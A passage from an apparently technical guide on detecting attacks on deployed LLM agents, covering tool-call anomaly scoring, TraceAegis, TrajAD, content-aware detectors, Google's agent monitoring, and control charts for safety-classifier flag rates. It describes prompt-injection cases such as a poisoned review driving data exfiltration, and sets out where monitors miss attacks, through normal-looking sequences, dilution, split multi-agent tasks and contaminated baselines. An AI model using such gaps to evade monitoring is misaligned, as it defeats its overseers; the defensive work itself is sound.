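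The *surprisal* of a transition is −log₂ P, measured in bits. A transition with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. The score for a session is the mean over its transitions. Here are two sessions, leaving out the step that ends each one:

| Session | Transition | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | start → `lookup_order` | 0.6 | 0.74 |
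| | `lookup_order` → `issue_refund` | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| | `issue_refund` → `send_email` | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| | **Mean** | | **0.7** |
| Odd session | start → `lookup_order` | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| | `lookup_order` → `send_email` | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| | `send_email` → `lookup_order` | 0.02 | 5.64 |
| | **Mean** | | **4.3** |

In the unusual session, the agent emails an order's details without refunding anything and then looks up another order. The poisoned review could cause this, but so could a shopper who wants copies of two receipts. The score shows only that few past sessions looked like this one.

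Smoothing makes the score depend on how much data the company has. If the baseline contains 10,000 calls to `lookup_order`, none followed by `escalate`, the first `escalate` after `lookup_order` has a surprisal of 13.3 bits. With only 20 such calls in the baseline, it would be 4.6 bits. A rarely used tool therefore needs its own minimum number of calls. For example, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a state in its Markov chains only if the agents visited it at least 20 times.

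One previous call may also be too little context. A *second-order* model uses the last two calls, so it can distinguish an email after a lookup and a refund from an email after an escalation and a refund. It also has more probabilities to estimate, 84 instead of 20 for the support agent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* chooses between the two models with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. By this test, the support agent's second-order model is worth using only if it raises the log-likelihood of the baseline, a measure of how well the model fits, by more than 64. With a month of traffic it probably would, but a single new shop may not have enough sessions.

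### Execution units and behavioural rules

A Markov model treats a harmless change of order as a small surprise each time. If an agent has to consult two databases and either can come first, the detector ought to treat both orders as the same behaviour. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, designed a detector that does this. It needs only the tools' inputs, outputs and order, which a company can record at a gateway between the agent and its tools. It works in five steps:

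1. Collect traces of normal sessions.
2. Arrange the tools in levels according to the order in which they appear. Tools that can swap places end up on the same level.
3. Split each trace into *execution units*, short paths that go down one level at a time. In a clinic's agent, a patient with a sore ankle and anxiety may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry. The trace becomes two units, one for each department, whichever the agent consulted first.
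4. Group the units that have the same sequence of tools, and have a language model summarise their arguments as a rule. For example, knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
5. Split each new trace in the same way. Report it if it contains a unit that never occurred in the normal traces, or if a familiar unit breaks its rule.

For the support agent, one unit would be a lookup followed by a refund. The rule might require the lookup to return an order inside the shop's refund window.

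Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each had 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had a new sequence of calls, and the rest had a familiar sequence whose content didn't make sense, such as a patient with foot pain sent to an ear, nose and throat department. For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to five language models without the units and rules. The table gives the F1 scores.

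| Language model | Clinic: model alone | Clinic: with TraceAegis | Purchasing: model alone | Purchasing: with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Splitting the traces mattered more than the rules. With GPT-OSS-120B, the clinic score fell from 0.95 to 0.89 without the rules and to 0.50 without the split, which is far below what the same model scored alone. Rules drawn from whole traces mixed several kinds of visit, and one rule left out a department.

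A detector with these scores would still raise many false alerts. The published precision and recall imply that the DeepSeek-V3 version flagged about 3% of normal clinic traces and 7% of normal purchasing traces. At those rates, the support agent's 10,000 daily sessions would produce between 300 and 700 false alerts a day.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a working vulnerability-detection agent at a technology company, where an internal team staged attacks. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 sequences the team had tampered with. In one, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the checks it was supposed to describe. No single call in that sequence contained obviously malicious text. The detection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many normal runs TraceAegis would have flagged.

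TraceAegis builds its profile only from normal traces, so the profile included none of the attacks in these tests. It did cover the workflows, because the test traces came from the agents it had profiled. A contaminated baseline would do more harm in TraceAegis than in a Markov model, because TraceAegis classifies a unit as known once it has occurred in a normal trace, and further traces can add units but can't remove any. A single hijacked session in the baseline would make its sequence acceptable until the company rebuilt the profile.

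### A model that checks each step

TraceAegis needs a profile of each agent. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one small language model to find mistakes in the traces of many agents. At regular intervals, the model checks the session so far and outputs either an approval or the first step that went wrong. The agent can then go back to the point before that step and try again.

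Real traces with labelled mistakes are scarce, so the researchers made their own. They took successful traces from 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household work. In each trace, they altered a step by introducing an error, adding a pointless detour, or making the agent carry on when it should have stopped. Another language model then wrote the rest of the session. This gave 63,484 traces, half of them normal. People checked 500 of the traces and agreed with the label for the type of mistake in 96% of cases.

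The researchers kept a tenth of the data for testing. TrajAD, which has four billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 82%, compared with 70% for the same model without the extra training. TrajAD also identified the faulty step and described the mistake roughly correctly in 54% of cases, while no untrained model did so in more than 9%. An untrained model with twice as many parameters did no better overall, so a company probably can't fix the problem by using a larger general-purpose model as the checker.

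To test TrajAD on new tasks, the researchers trained a version without household tasks and then tested it on them. Its F1 score was 83%, almost the same as the 84% for the version trained on those tasks, but its success at identifying the faulty step fell from 53% to 38%. TrajAD can therefore detect a mistake in an unfamiliar kind of task much more reliably than it can identify the faulty step. However, the same procedure had planted the mistakes in the training and test traces, so the experiment didn't test TrajAD on new kinds of mistake.

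TrajAD is better evidence about errors than about attacks, because a hijacked agent may carry out the attacker's task without detours or failed calls. Going back a step also works only for actions that the company can undo. The support agent can repeat a database query, but it can't recall an email that has reached a stranger.

### Reading the content of calls

The order of calls may reveal less about an attack than their content does. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared the two for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting language models to tools. The main data came from the RAS-Eval benchmark, with 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks. The attacks changed a tool's arguments, its response, or both.

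Zavrak represented each session as a graph in which each tool call is a point, linked to the next call and to any later call whose arguments repeat part of its response. In the *metadata* version, each point contains the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response. In the *content* version, it contains embeddings of the arguments and the response instead. The best graph model had an AUROC of 0.64 with metadata and 0.92 with content.

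The graph was unnecessary, because XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 from a summary of each session's embeddings that left out the order of the calls. It caught 93% of the attacks and flagged 7% of the normal sessions, though each test included only about 120 normal sessions.

Results depended heavily on whether the test tasks were new. If the company splits its sessions at random, the same task appears in both the training and test data, and the detector can learn which tools belong to which task. Zavrak measured the effect with one of the graph models:

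| Information | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A company that tests a metadata detector in the usual way, by holding back individual sessions, would conclude that it works well, then find it close to useless when a shop introduces a new kind of request. The company should also hold back whole types of request for testing.

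The content results also have limitations. All the attacks were on a single model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may partly have recognised that model's writing style. On a second benchmark with shorter sessions and more than 2,000 tools, the best AUROC was only 0.78. Each benchmark used the same kinds of attack in training and testing, so neither shows how well new kinds would be detected.

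Getting enough labels is another practical problem. In a separate experiment with five splits of the tasks, a graph model scored 0.94 with all the training labels and 0.80 with a tenth of them. Pre-training the model on normal sessions did not make up for the missing labels. The support agent's company may have only a handful of confirmed attacks, so it would have to stage attacks of its own, as it would to test a prompt classifier.

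Zavrak's comparison also shows that the detector may be little better than guessing if the log contains only metadata. Labelling each email "own address" or "other address" in the log would partly avoid this problem.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Running a language model over every trace is expensive. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview since September 2026, uses a cheaper method to choose which traces the model examines. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Simple statistical models and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic for outliers. A language model then examines the unusual sessions and writes an explanation of each one. The last layer looks closely at individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

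*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls `list_inventory` repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. Every call can succeed, and the agent may break no explicit policy.

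A Markov model would probably give this session a low anomaly score, because a second call to `list_inventory` normally follows the first. The number of calls is unusual, and a simple count would reveal it. Deciding what the user wanted is harder, because an employee doing a stocktake and a competitor copying the catalogue could type the same request and cause the same calls. A language model can summarise the session, but someone who knows who the user is may have to judge the intent.

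The layers save money but detect fewer attacks. If the statistical pass flags 80% of attacks and the language model recognises 90% of those, the system finds 72%. A better language model can't catch the 20% of attacks that never reach it. The company should also send it a small random sample of sessions that the statistical pass didn't flag, to estimate how many attacks that pass misses.

*Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results that Google published for one detector within the system. The detector, announced in December 2026, looks for users or agents that waste tokens. In Google's tests on simulated reviews of legal documents, the share of deliberately wasteful sessions that the system caught rose from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. However, wasted tokens are a different problem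 from stolen order details, and a simulation by the vendor is weak evidence about real traffic.

The wasted-token checks run about two minutes behind the conversation, and the rest of the system also runs in the background to avoid slowing the agent down. That is fast enough for an investigation, but the support agent can email a stranger within seconds. To meet its own requirement to hold an unexpected refund or email, the company would still need a simpler check that runs before the tool call.

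A company using the product would also rely on Google's definition of an anomaly. The built-in categories include tool misuse, privilege abuse, runaway loops and agents that abandon their role. According to Google Cloud's documentation, each finding has a confidence score between 0 and 1, so a company can choose its own cut-off. But an auditor can't tell from the score which past sessions formed the baseline. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec says Google is working on letting customers define anomalies for their own business and test the definitions on past traffic. That would fit CC7.2 much better. The product also requires customers to record prompts and responses, so a company that has promised shoppers not to keep their messages may be unable to use it.

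### When the order of calls is misleading

A harmful session can have a normal sequence of tool calls. If an attacker persuades the support agent to refund someone else's lamp, the agent calls the lookup, refund and email tools in the usual order, and the session scores 0.7 bits. Forrest and colleagues accepted this weakness when they chose to ignore the parameters of system calls. They also expected to miss an intruder who used another person's account, because the programs would behave normally.

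Content detectors help less with this than their overall scores suggest. Zavrak found that a graph model caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% of the 57 that changed arguments alone. Replacing one file name or order number with another barely alters the embedding. TraceAegis did much better on familiar sequences with the wrong content, finding 148 of 150 in the clinic test with DeepSeek-V3. But the clinic was an easy case, because a short list of symptoms determines the right department. It's much harder to write a rule for whether a shopper's story justifies a refund.

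The company can also include some arguments in the Markov model. It could split `send_email` into "own address" and "other address", and `issue_refund` into amounts below and above $50. Each split makes the model more sensitive but leaves less data for each transition, so the company should make only the distinctions that affect its commitments to customers.

New workflows cause the opposite problem. If the company gives the agent a fifth tool that tracks parcels, every transition to and from it will be new, so thousands of normal sessions will get high anomaly scores on the first day. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on analysing software logs with language models, describes changing software, rare events and scarce labels as persistent difficulties in the field. For a planned change, the company can run artificial sessions, as in the sendmail experiments, to cover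 the new tool's normal uses before any shopper reaches it.

Changing the model can have a similar effect even when the tools stay the same. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a randomised test at the data company Funnel in which some tasks went to Claude Opus 4.8 and others to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Opus averaged 11 tool calls and GLM 19. A detector whose baseline came from Opus would probably have flagged many of the GLM sessions, although nobody was attacking the agent.

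In one of the GLM runs, the agent sent the same database query 254 times. The tool showed only a preview of 20 rows, and the agent kept querying for more. Every query succeeded, so a monitor for failed calls would have reported nothing. Mean surprisal is also a poor measure of such loops. If a query normally follows another query 70% of the time, each repetition adds only about 0.5 bits, and the loop has a lower mean surprisal than the support agent's standard refund.

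Long sessions can also dilute an attack, just as a long message dilutes a string of gibberish. If the two rare transitions in the odd session above occurred among 38 ordinary ones, the mean would be just under 1 bit. A sliding window helps here too, because the highest score for any three consecutive transitions is still 4.3. Longer sessions contain more of these runs, so they are more likely to produce a high score by chance. The company should compare them with past sessions of similar length.

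A simple limit on the number of steps may do more harm than good. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a rule written to stop an agent after a long series of steps. The developers disabled it when they found that tasks with more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time. For their agent, a long session usually meant a hard task that was going well. Counting identical calls, with the same tool and the same arguments, would have caught Funnel's loop without interrupting most of those tasks. It wouldn't catch fifty lookups of fifty different orders, so lookups still need their own count per session.

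When several agents work together, an attack may be spread across their tool calls so that no single agent's sequence contains all of it. Suppose the company splits its support agent in two, one to look up orders and one to email customers. The poisoned review makes the order agent collect fifty orders and pass them on as a "summary", which the mail agent sends to an outside address. Because only the order agent queries the database and only the mail agent sends email, a separate profile of each would contain no transition from lookup to email.

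The company therefore needs one trace for the whole task, with each handover between agents recorded as a step. The trace should link each call to whatever caused it, because two agents working at the same time will interleave their calls in an arbitrary order. Zavrak's links between a response and the arguments of later calls could connect the stolen orders to the email, but they depend on matching text and would fail if the order agent paraphrased the details.

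### Lists of permitted calls

A company can also write down what the agent is allowed to do and refuse everything else. Forrest and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work in which researchers formally specified the system calls and parameters a program could use. They avoided the labour of writing a specification because they only had to record normal runs.

For the support agent, the labour is small. Ordinary code outside the model could enforce four rules:

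- `lookup_order` accepts only orders that belong to the shopper in the session.
- `issue_refund` requires an earlier lookup of the same order, a purchase date inside the shop's window and an amount of no more than $100.
- `send_email` writes only to the address on the shopper's account.
- `escalate` is always available.

These rules block the first attempt to steal an order through the poisoned review by stopping the call before it runs. They need no baseline, so they work from the first day, and they work in every language. An engineer can test each rule with a few examples. A learned profile of the same agent would need weeks of data and might still miss the attack if the baseline already included it.

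A list is enough to control an agent if it has few tools, code can check every argument that matters, and nobody needs to know why the shopper wants something. The support agent has 25 possible transitions, including the start and end of a session, and an engineer could review them all in an afternoon. An agent with the 34 tools in RAS-Eval would have 1,225. A list of tools provides almost no control over agents that write and run their own code, because one permitted tool can do nearly anything.

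Lists also can't show whether a permitted call is right. If a shopper asks how tall the lamp is and the agent refunds it, the refund may satisfy every rule above. Google's *semantic governance policies*, a separate preview product, use a language model to check each proposed call before it runs. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that the call must match what the user asked for and comply with rules the company has written in plain language. In one of Google's examples, a planning document contains hidden instructions for a finance agent to delete some draft files. The agent has permission to delete drafts, but the check blocks the call because the user never asked for it.

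That check would probably stop the mistaken refund too, but its results can vary between runs. Google recommends that customers first run it without blocking anything and use it alongside other controls. For a limit such as $100, ordinary code is cheaper and always gives the same result.

Rules that check each call separately also miss changes in the number of calls. If refunds rise from 300 to 900 a day, each one may still go to the right person, within the refund window and below the limit.

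Companies can also keep a list of forbidden actions. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists an alert for any command that searches the agent's environment for passwords or private keys. The support agent has no legitimate reason to run such a command, so one occurrence is enough to trigger an alert. Such a list helps detect well-known techniques but is always incomplete. It would miss the poisoned review attack, because looking up an order and sending an email are both part of the agent's job.

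Blocking a call does not by itself satisfy CC7.2, because someone still has to analyse the attempt. The company should log every refused call, along with the rule that refused it and the text the model had just read. Honest shoppers will cause some refusals, for example by mistyping an order number. But if the agent normally has 20 refused lookups a day and suddenly has 400, all soon after it retrieved the same review, the company has found an attack, even though the attack failed.

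## Changes in how often safety classifiers flag outputs

When an attack involves no unusual prompts or tool calls, the company may learn of it only because its safety classifier flags more outputs than usual. But the number of flags also varies by chance from day to day and can rise for reasons unrelated to an attack.

### Flag rate and refusal rate

The *flag rate* is the share of outputs that the classifier labels as disallowed. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the service declines, whether the model refuses or the classifier blocks its answer. The two can move in opposite directions. If a new model declines abusive requests more often, the refusal rate rises, but the flag rate falls because a polite refusal contains nothing to flag.

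Anthropic has published several production figures for its constitutional classifiers, which use a written list of permitted and forbidden content to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes three early versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that ran in the background on a month of real traffic. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it also gave a figure for the model's wider safeguards.

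| System | Published rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved version (Sharma and colleagues) | About 1.74% | False positives on Claude.ai traffic |
| Version for chemical weapons only (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.38 percentage points | Increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers, in 5,000 conversations |
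| Production system, December 2025 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.05% | Queries flagged |
| Fable 5 at launch (Anthropic) | Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered |

These rates are hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues present their 0.05% as an improvement on the earlier 0.38%, but the first is a share of queries and the second is an increase measured in conversations. That increase amounts to only about 19 conversations, and Anthropic reported that it was not statistically significant.

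A company can't copy a normal flag rate from another company's service. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but on production traffic one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%.

The company's definition also has to state which decision counts as a flag. In the December system, a low-compute first stage sent 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, about 110 times the share that the system finally flagged. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that can block a message or refer it to a human reviewer. In the same run, the filter had a detection rate of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70% if referrals counted as detections, but 0.80% and 1.51% if they didn't.

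Measuring refusals can introduce further errors. Many companies search outputs for phrases such as "I can't help with". In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), such a filter flagged 67 responses, of which 63 were real refusals. All 54 responses that began with such a phrase were refusals, but four of the other 13 were long, substantive answers that contained one. A reply from the support agent such as "I can't refund this order, but I can replace the lamp" would probably cause the same error.

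### Control limits

Suppose the support agent has grown to 50,000 outputs a day and the classifier normally flags 0.4% of them, or 200. A *p-chart*, which factories use to monitor the share of defective products, plots the rate for each day between two control limits:

limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the normal rate and *n* is the number of outputs that day. The square root is the standard deviation of the rate if every output has the same chance of a flag and the flags are independent. For the support agent, one standard deviation is about 14 flags a day, so the limits are 158 and 242 flags. If nothing has changed, the daily count will fall outside them by chance about once a year.

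A large shop with 2,000 outputs a day should have eight flags a day, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The upper limit is about 16. The lower one would be slightly below zero, so there is no lower limit.

The three-standard-deviation rule is also less accurate with so few flags. The chance of 17 or more is about 0.37%, nearly three times what a bell-shaped distribution would give. SAS's *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* describes an alternative, *probability limits*, in which the company first chooses how often it will accept a false alert. If it accepts a 0.1% chance on each side, the shop's chart should trigger an alert at 19 or more flags, or at none. A day without flags would happen by chance about once in eight years, so it warrants an alert even though the standard formula gives no lower limit.

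A chart for each shop can reveal attacks that don't show up on the overall chart. Nine extra flags would take this shop from 8 to 17, outside the standard limits, but would take the whole service only from 200 to 209, which is normal for a day. However, watching many charts at once produces more false alerts.

### Extra variation from repeated users

Flags are rarely independent. A shopper who gets one blocked answer often rephrases the request and gets another.

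Suppose 100 of the 200 daily flags come from shoppers with one flag each, and the other 100 come from five persistent accounts with 20 each. If the number of such accounts varies at random, the variance of the daily total is 100 × 1² + 5 × 20² = 2,100. The standard deviation is therefore 46 flags instead of 14. With limits of 158 and 242, the chart would raise a false alert on about one day in three.

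The company can calculate the standard deviation from past daily totals, which include this variation. It can also use a *cluster bootstrap*, which draws whole accounts at random from past data, adds up their flags, and repeats this thousands of times to estimate how much the total varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same technique for reviews of scientific papers, drawing whole papers because reviews of the same paper are not independent. For the support agent, the bootstrap would capture variation between accounts but not between Mondays and Saturdays.

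Both methods widen the limits, to about 63 and 337 in this example, which makes the chart less sensitive. Counting flagged accounts avoids this problem. The company would expect 105 flagged accounts a day, with limits of about 74 and 136, so a campaign that used 50 new accounts would stand out. The company should also limit flags per account, because a single account with 150 flags would add only one to the daily count.

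### Small, lasting shifts

A p-chart tests each day separately, so it is slow to detect a small change that persists. If the flag rate rises from 0.4% to 0.428%, the average number of flags per day rises by one standard deviation, from 200 to 214. On most days the count will still be well below the upper control limit of 242.

An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) combines each day with the days before it:

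EWMA today = *λ* × today's flags + (1 − *λ*) × EWMA yesterday

With *λ* = 0.2, today's value has a weight of one fifth in the average. The average's standard deviation settles at a third of that of the daily values, so the limits for the average are 186 and 214.

A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up departures from the normal level. To detect a rise, the company calculates

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + (today's flags − 200) / 14.1 − *k*)

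and raises an alert when *S* passes a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. A second sum with the signs reversed detects a fall. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best *k* is half the shift that the company wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, that is 0.5, and *h* is often 5.

Here are both charts after a small rise in the flag rate:

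| Day | Flags | EWMA (limit 214) | CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 202.4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 221 | 206.1 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 205 | 205.9 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 218 | 208.3 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 226 | 211.9 | 3.31 |
| 6 | 209 | 211.3 | 3.45 |
| 7 | 216 | 212.2 | 4.08 |
| 8 | 223 | 214.4 | 5.21 |

Both raise an alert on the eighth day, although no single day came near the p-chart's limit.

Statisticians compare charts by their *average run length*, the expected number of observations before an alert. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. For a p-chart with three-standard-deviation limits, it is about 370 days without a change and 44 days after a shift of one standard deviation. A worked example from JMP, a statistics program, gives about 465 and 10 for a CUSUM chart. For a shift of this size, the CUSUM chart therefore produces fewer false alerts and detects the change sooner,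 but the company should also keep the p-chart because it detects a sudden large jump sooner.

According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, these figures assume the company knows the true baseline, which is unlikely in practice. If the company estimates the baseline from 28 days of data, the estimate will typically be off by about 2.7 flags. If it is too low by that much, the CUSUM chart will give a false alert about every 200 days instead of every 465.

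After a restart, the company can begin the sum at *h*/2 instead of zero. In an example from SigmaXL, this cuts the average time to detect a shift from about 10 observations to 6 but makes false alerts slightly more frequent. The faster detection is worth the extra false alerts just after a new model goes live, when a change is most likely.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

The flag rate is not the share of outputs that are really disallowed. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of disallowed outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of allowed outputs that it leaves alone. If *π* is the true share of disallowed outputs, the observed flag rate *p* is

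*p* = sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

*π* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the support agent's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.7%. With an observed rate of 0.4%, the true rate is 0.001 / 0.897, or about 0.11%. Of the 200 daily flags, about 50 are real and 150 are false alarms.

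If the specificity then falls to 99.6%, false alarms rise to about 200 and total flags to 250. The flag rate is now 0.5%, above the control limit, although the outputs have not changed. The specificity fell by only a tenth of a percentage point, but nearly all outputs are harmless, so the change applies to nearly 50,000 of them.

For the same reason, a small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected rate substantially. If the company estimates the specificity from 1,000 harmless outputs and the classifier flags three of them, the true false-positive rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.9%. The corrected rate could be almost as high as the observed one, or below zero. To estimate the false-positive rate to within about 10% of its value, the company would need around 33,000 labelled harmless outputs.

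Corrected rates can be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to film recommendations, estimating specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative rates to zero, which removes the impossible values but adds no information.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when a classifier is little better than guessing. The support agent's denominator is 0.897, which is large enough to avoid this, but its numerator is a problem because it is a small difference between two small numbers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate, and the company should report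 one.

It is cheaper to have reviewers read the flagged outputs. If 50 of 200 are real, the precision is 25%, and

*π* = *p* × precision / sensitivity

gives the same 0.11%. The standard error of the precision is only three percentage points, which amounts to about six flags a day. The company still needs to know the sensitivity, and it can't learn that from flagged outputs. It can estimate it by running the classifier on disallowed outputs that staff have written or collected, if these resemble what the agent actually produces.

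Reviewers should not see the classifier's decision. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form showed human labellers the automated verdict, which can pull their answers towards it. The company can mix some unflagged outputs into the review set and hide all the classifier's labels.

The correction also assumes that the classifier's error rates have stayed the same since the company measured them. A new model may write in a style that the classifier handles worse, and an attacker will look for outputs that the classifier misses. A corrected rate can help in an ordinary week, but the company shouldn't rely on it when investigating changes like these.

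### Finding the cause of a change

When the flag rate goes outside its limits, the cause is usually different prompts, a changed model, a changed classifier, or an attack. Four tests help distinguish these causes.

*Re-scoring stored outputs* is the quickest method. The company runs today's classifier on a day of old outputs and compares the new labels with the old. Because the texts are the same, random differences between days can't affect the comparison. If the classifier originally flagged 200 of them and now flags 250, the classifier has changed. In the example above, re-scoring would reveal the loss of specificity within the hour. The company needs permission to keep the outputs, and should store them separately from the text it deletes after 30 days.

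Changing a classifier can greatly change how often it flags outputs. In August 2026, biology-related "fallbacks" in Fable 5, where the service sends a request to a less capable model, dropped by about 85% in testing after Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A customer that counted fallbacks would have seen a large drop even though its users' behaviour hadn't changed. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could also get roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

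*Fixed test prompts* reveal changes in the model. Every night the company sends the same prompts through the agent, with simulated tools, and runs the classifier on the outputs. If the flag rate changes but the classifier still gives the stored outputs their old labels, the model or its system prompt has probably changed.

Ordinary prompts make a poor test set because 400 of them would produce only one or two flags a night. The company should choose prompts whose outputs the classifier flags about half the time. It would expect about 200 flags from 400 such prompts, with a standard deviation of at most 10, so a jump to 240 would be obvious. However, these borderline prompts exaggerate the effect of a model update, which can change the classifier's decision on 40 of them while barely affecting real shoppers.

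*Reweighting by prompt type* shows how much of a change comes from a different mix of requests. The company calculates this week's flag rate for each type and averages the rates using the baseline shares:

| Type of request | Baseline share | This week's share | Flag rate in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product questions | 50% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Deliveries | 30% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Refunds | 15% | 30% | 1.0% |
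| Account changes | 5% | 10% | 1.2% |
| **Overall flag rate** | **0.40%** | **0.56%** | |

The observed rate has risen to 0.56%, or 280 flags a day. Reweighted to the baseline shares of each request type, this week's rate would be 0.40%, so the change in the mix explains all of the increase. If the flag rate for refund requests had doubled to 2% instead, the reweighted rate would be 0.55%, and the company would need to look for another cause. Reweighting can't correct for changes within a type, such as refund requests that have become angrier after a botched delivery.

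A *human-labelled sample* shows whether more outputs are really disallowed. Suppose reviewers label 200 flags from before the rise and 200 from after it. If an attack has added 50 real violations a day to the usual 50, precision rises from 25% to 40%, which is easy to detect with this many labels. The loss of specificity would instead lower precision from 25% to 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Re-scoring is much more sensitive to small changes in the classifier.

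| Cause | Stored outputs, re-scored | Fixed test prompts | Reweighted flag rate | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Same labels | Unchanged | Returns to normal | Little change within each type |
| Changed model | Same labels | Changed | Stays high | More real violations, or more false alarms |
| Changed classifier | Different labels | Changed | Stays high | Mostly extra false alarms |
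| Attack | Same labels | Unchanged | Usually stays high | More real violations, often from a few accounts or one retrieved text |

A model change can raise the flag rate without making the text worse. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built scores a reply after every token and blocks it as soon as one score is too high. Longer replies give a classifier like this more chances to raise a false alarm.

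The patterns in the table are clear only when one thing has changed. If the provider updates the model in the same week as the November sales, the test prompts will show a change and reweighting will explain part of the rise. The company will have to estimate how much the update and the sales each contributed. An attacker may even prefer such a week, so reviewers should still look for clusters of accounts after they have found an innocent cause.

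### Silent model changes behind an API

A company that rents a model through an *application programming interface* (API) may not know when the model has changed. In 2025, infrastructure faults degraded Anthropic's Claude for weeks before anyone detected them, although they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. That year, xAI's Grok had three incidents on the social network X involving modified system prompts. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite both cases in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* as reasons for customers to run their own checks.

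*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, or to the API at two different times, and compares the two sets of answers using the maximum mean discrepancy. Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token.

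They tested the method on five open-weight models with 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected changes to the models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a 5% false-positive rate. The changes included *quantization*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money, and *watermarking*, which leaves a statistical mark in the text. The method detected the mildest form of quantization much less often. It also detected further training on programming data, even though the test prompts were unrelated to programming.

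In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta released. At a 5% false-positive rate, chance would account for only one or two of these. Some endpoints differed more from the official weights than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

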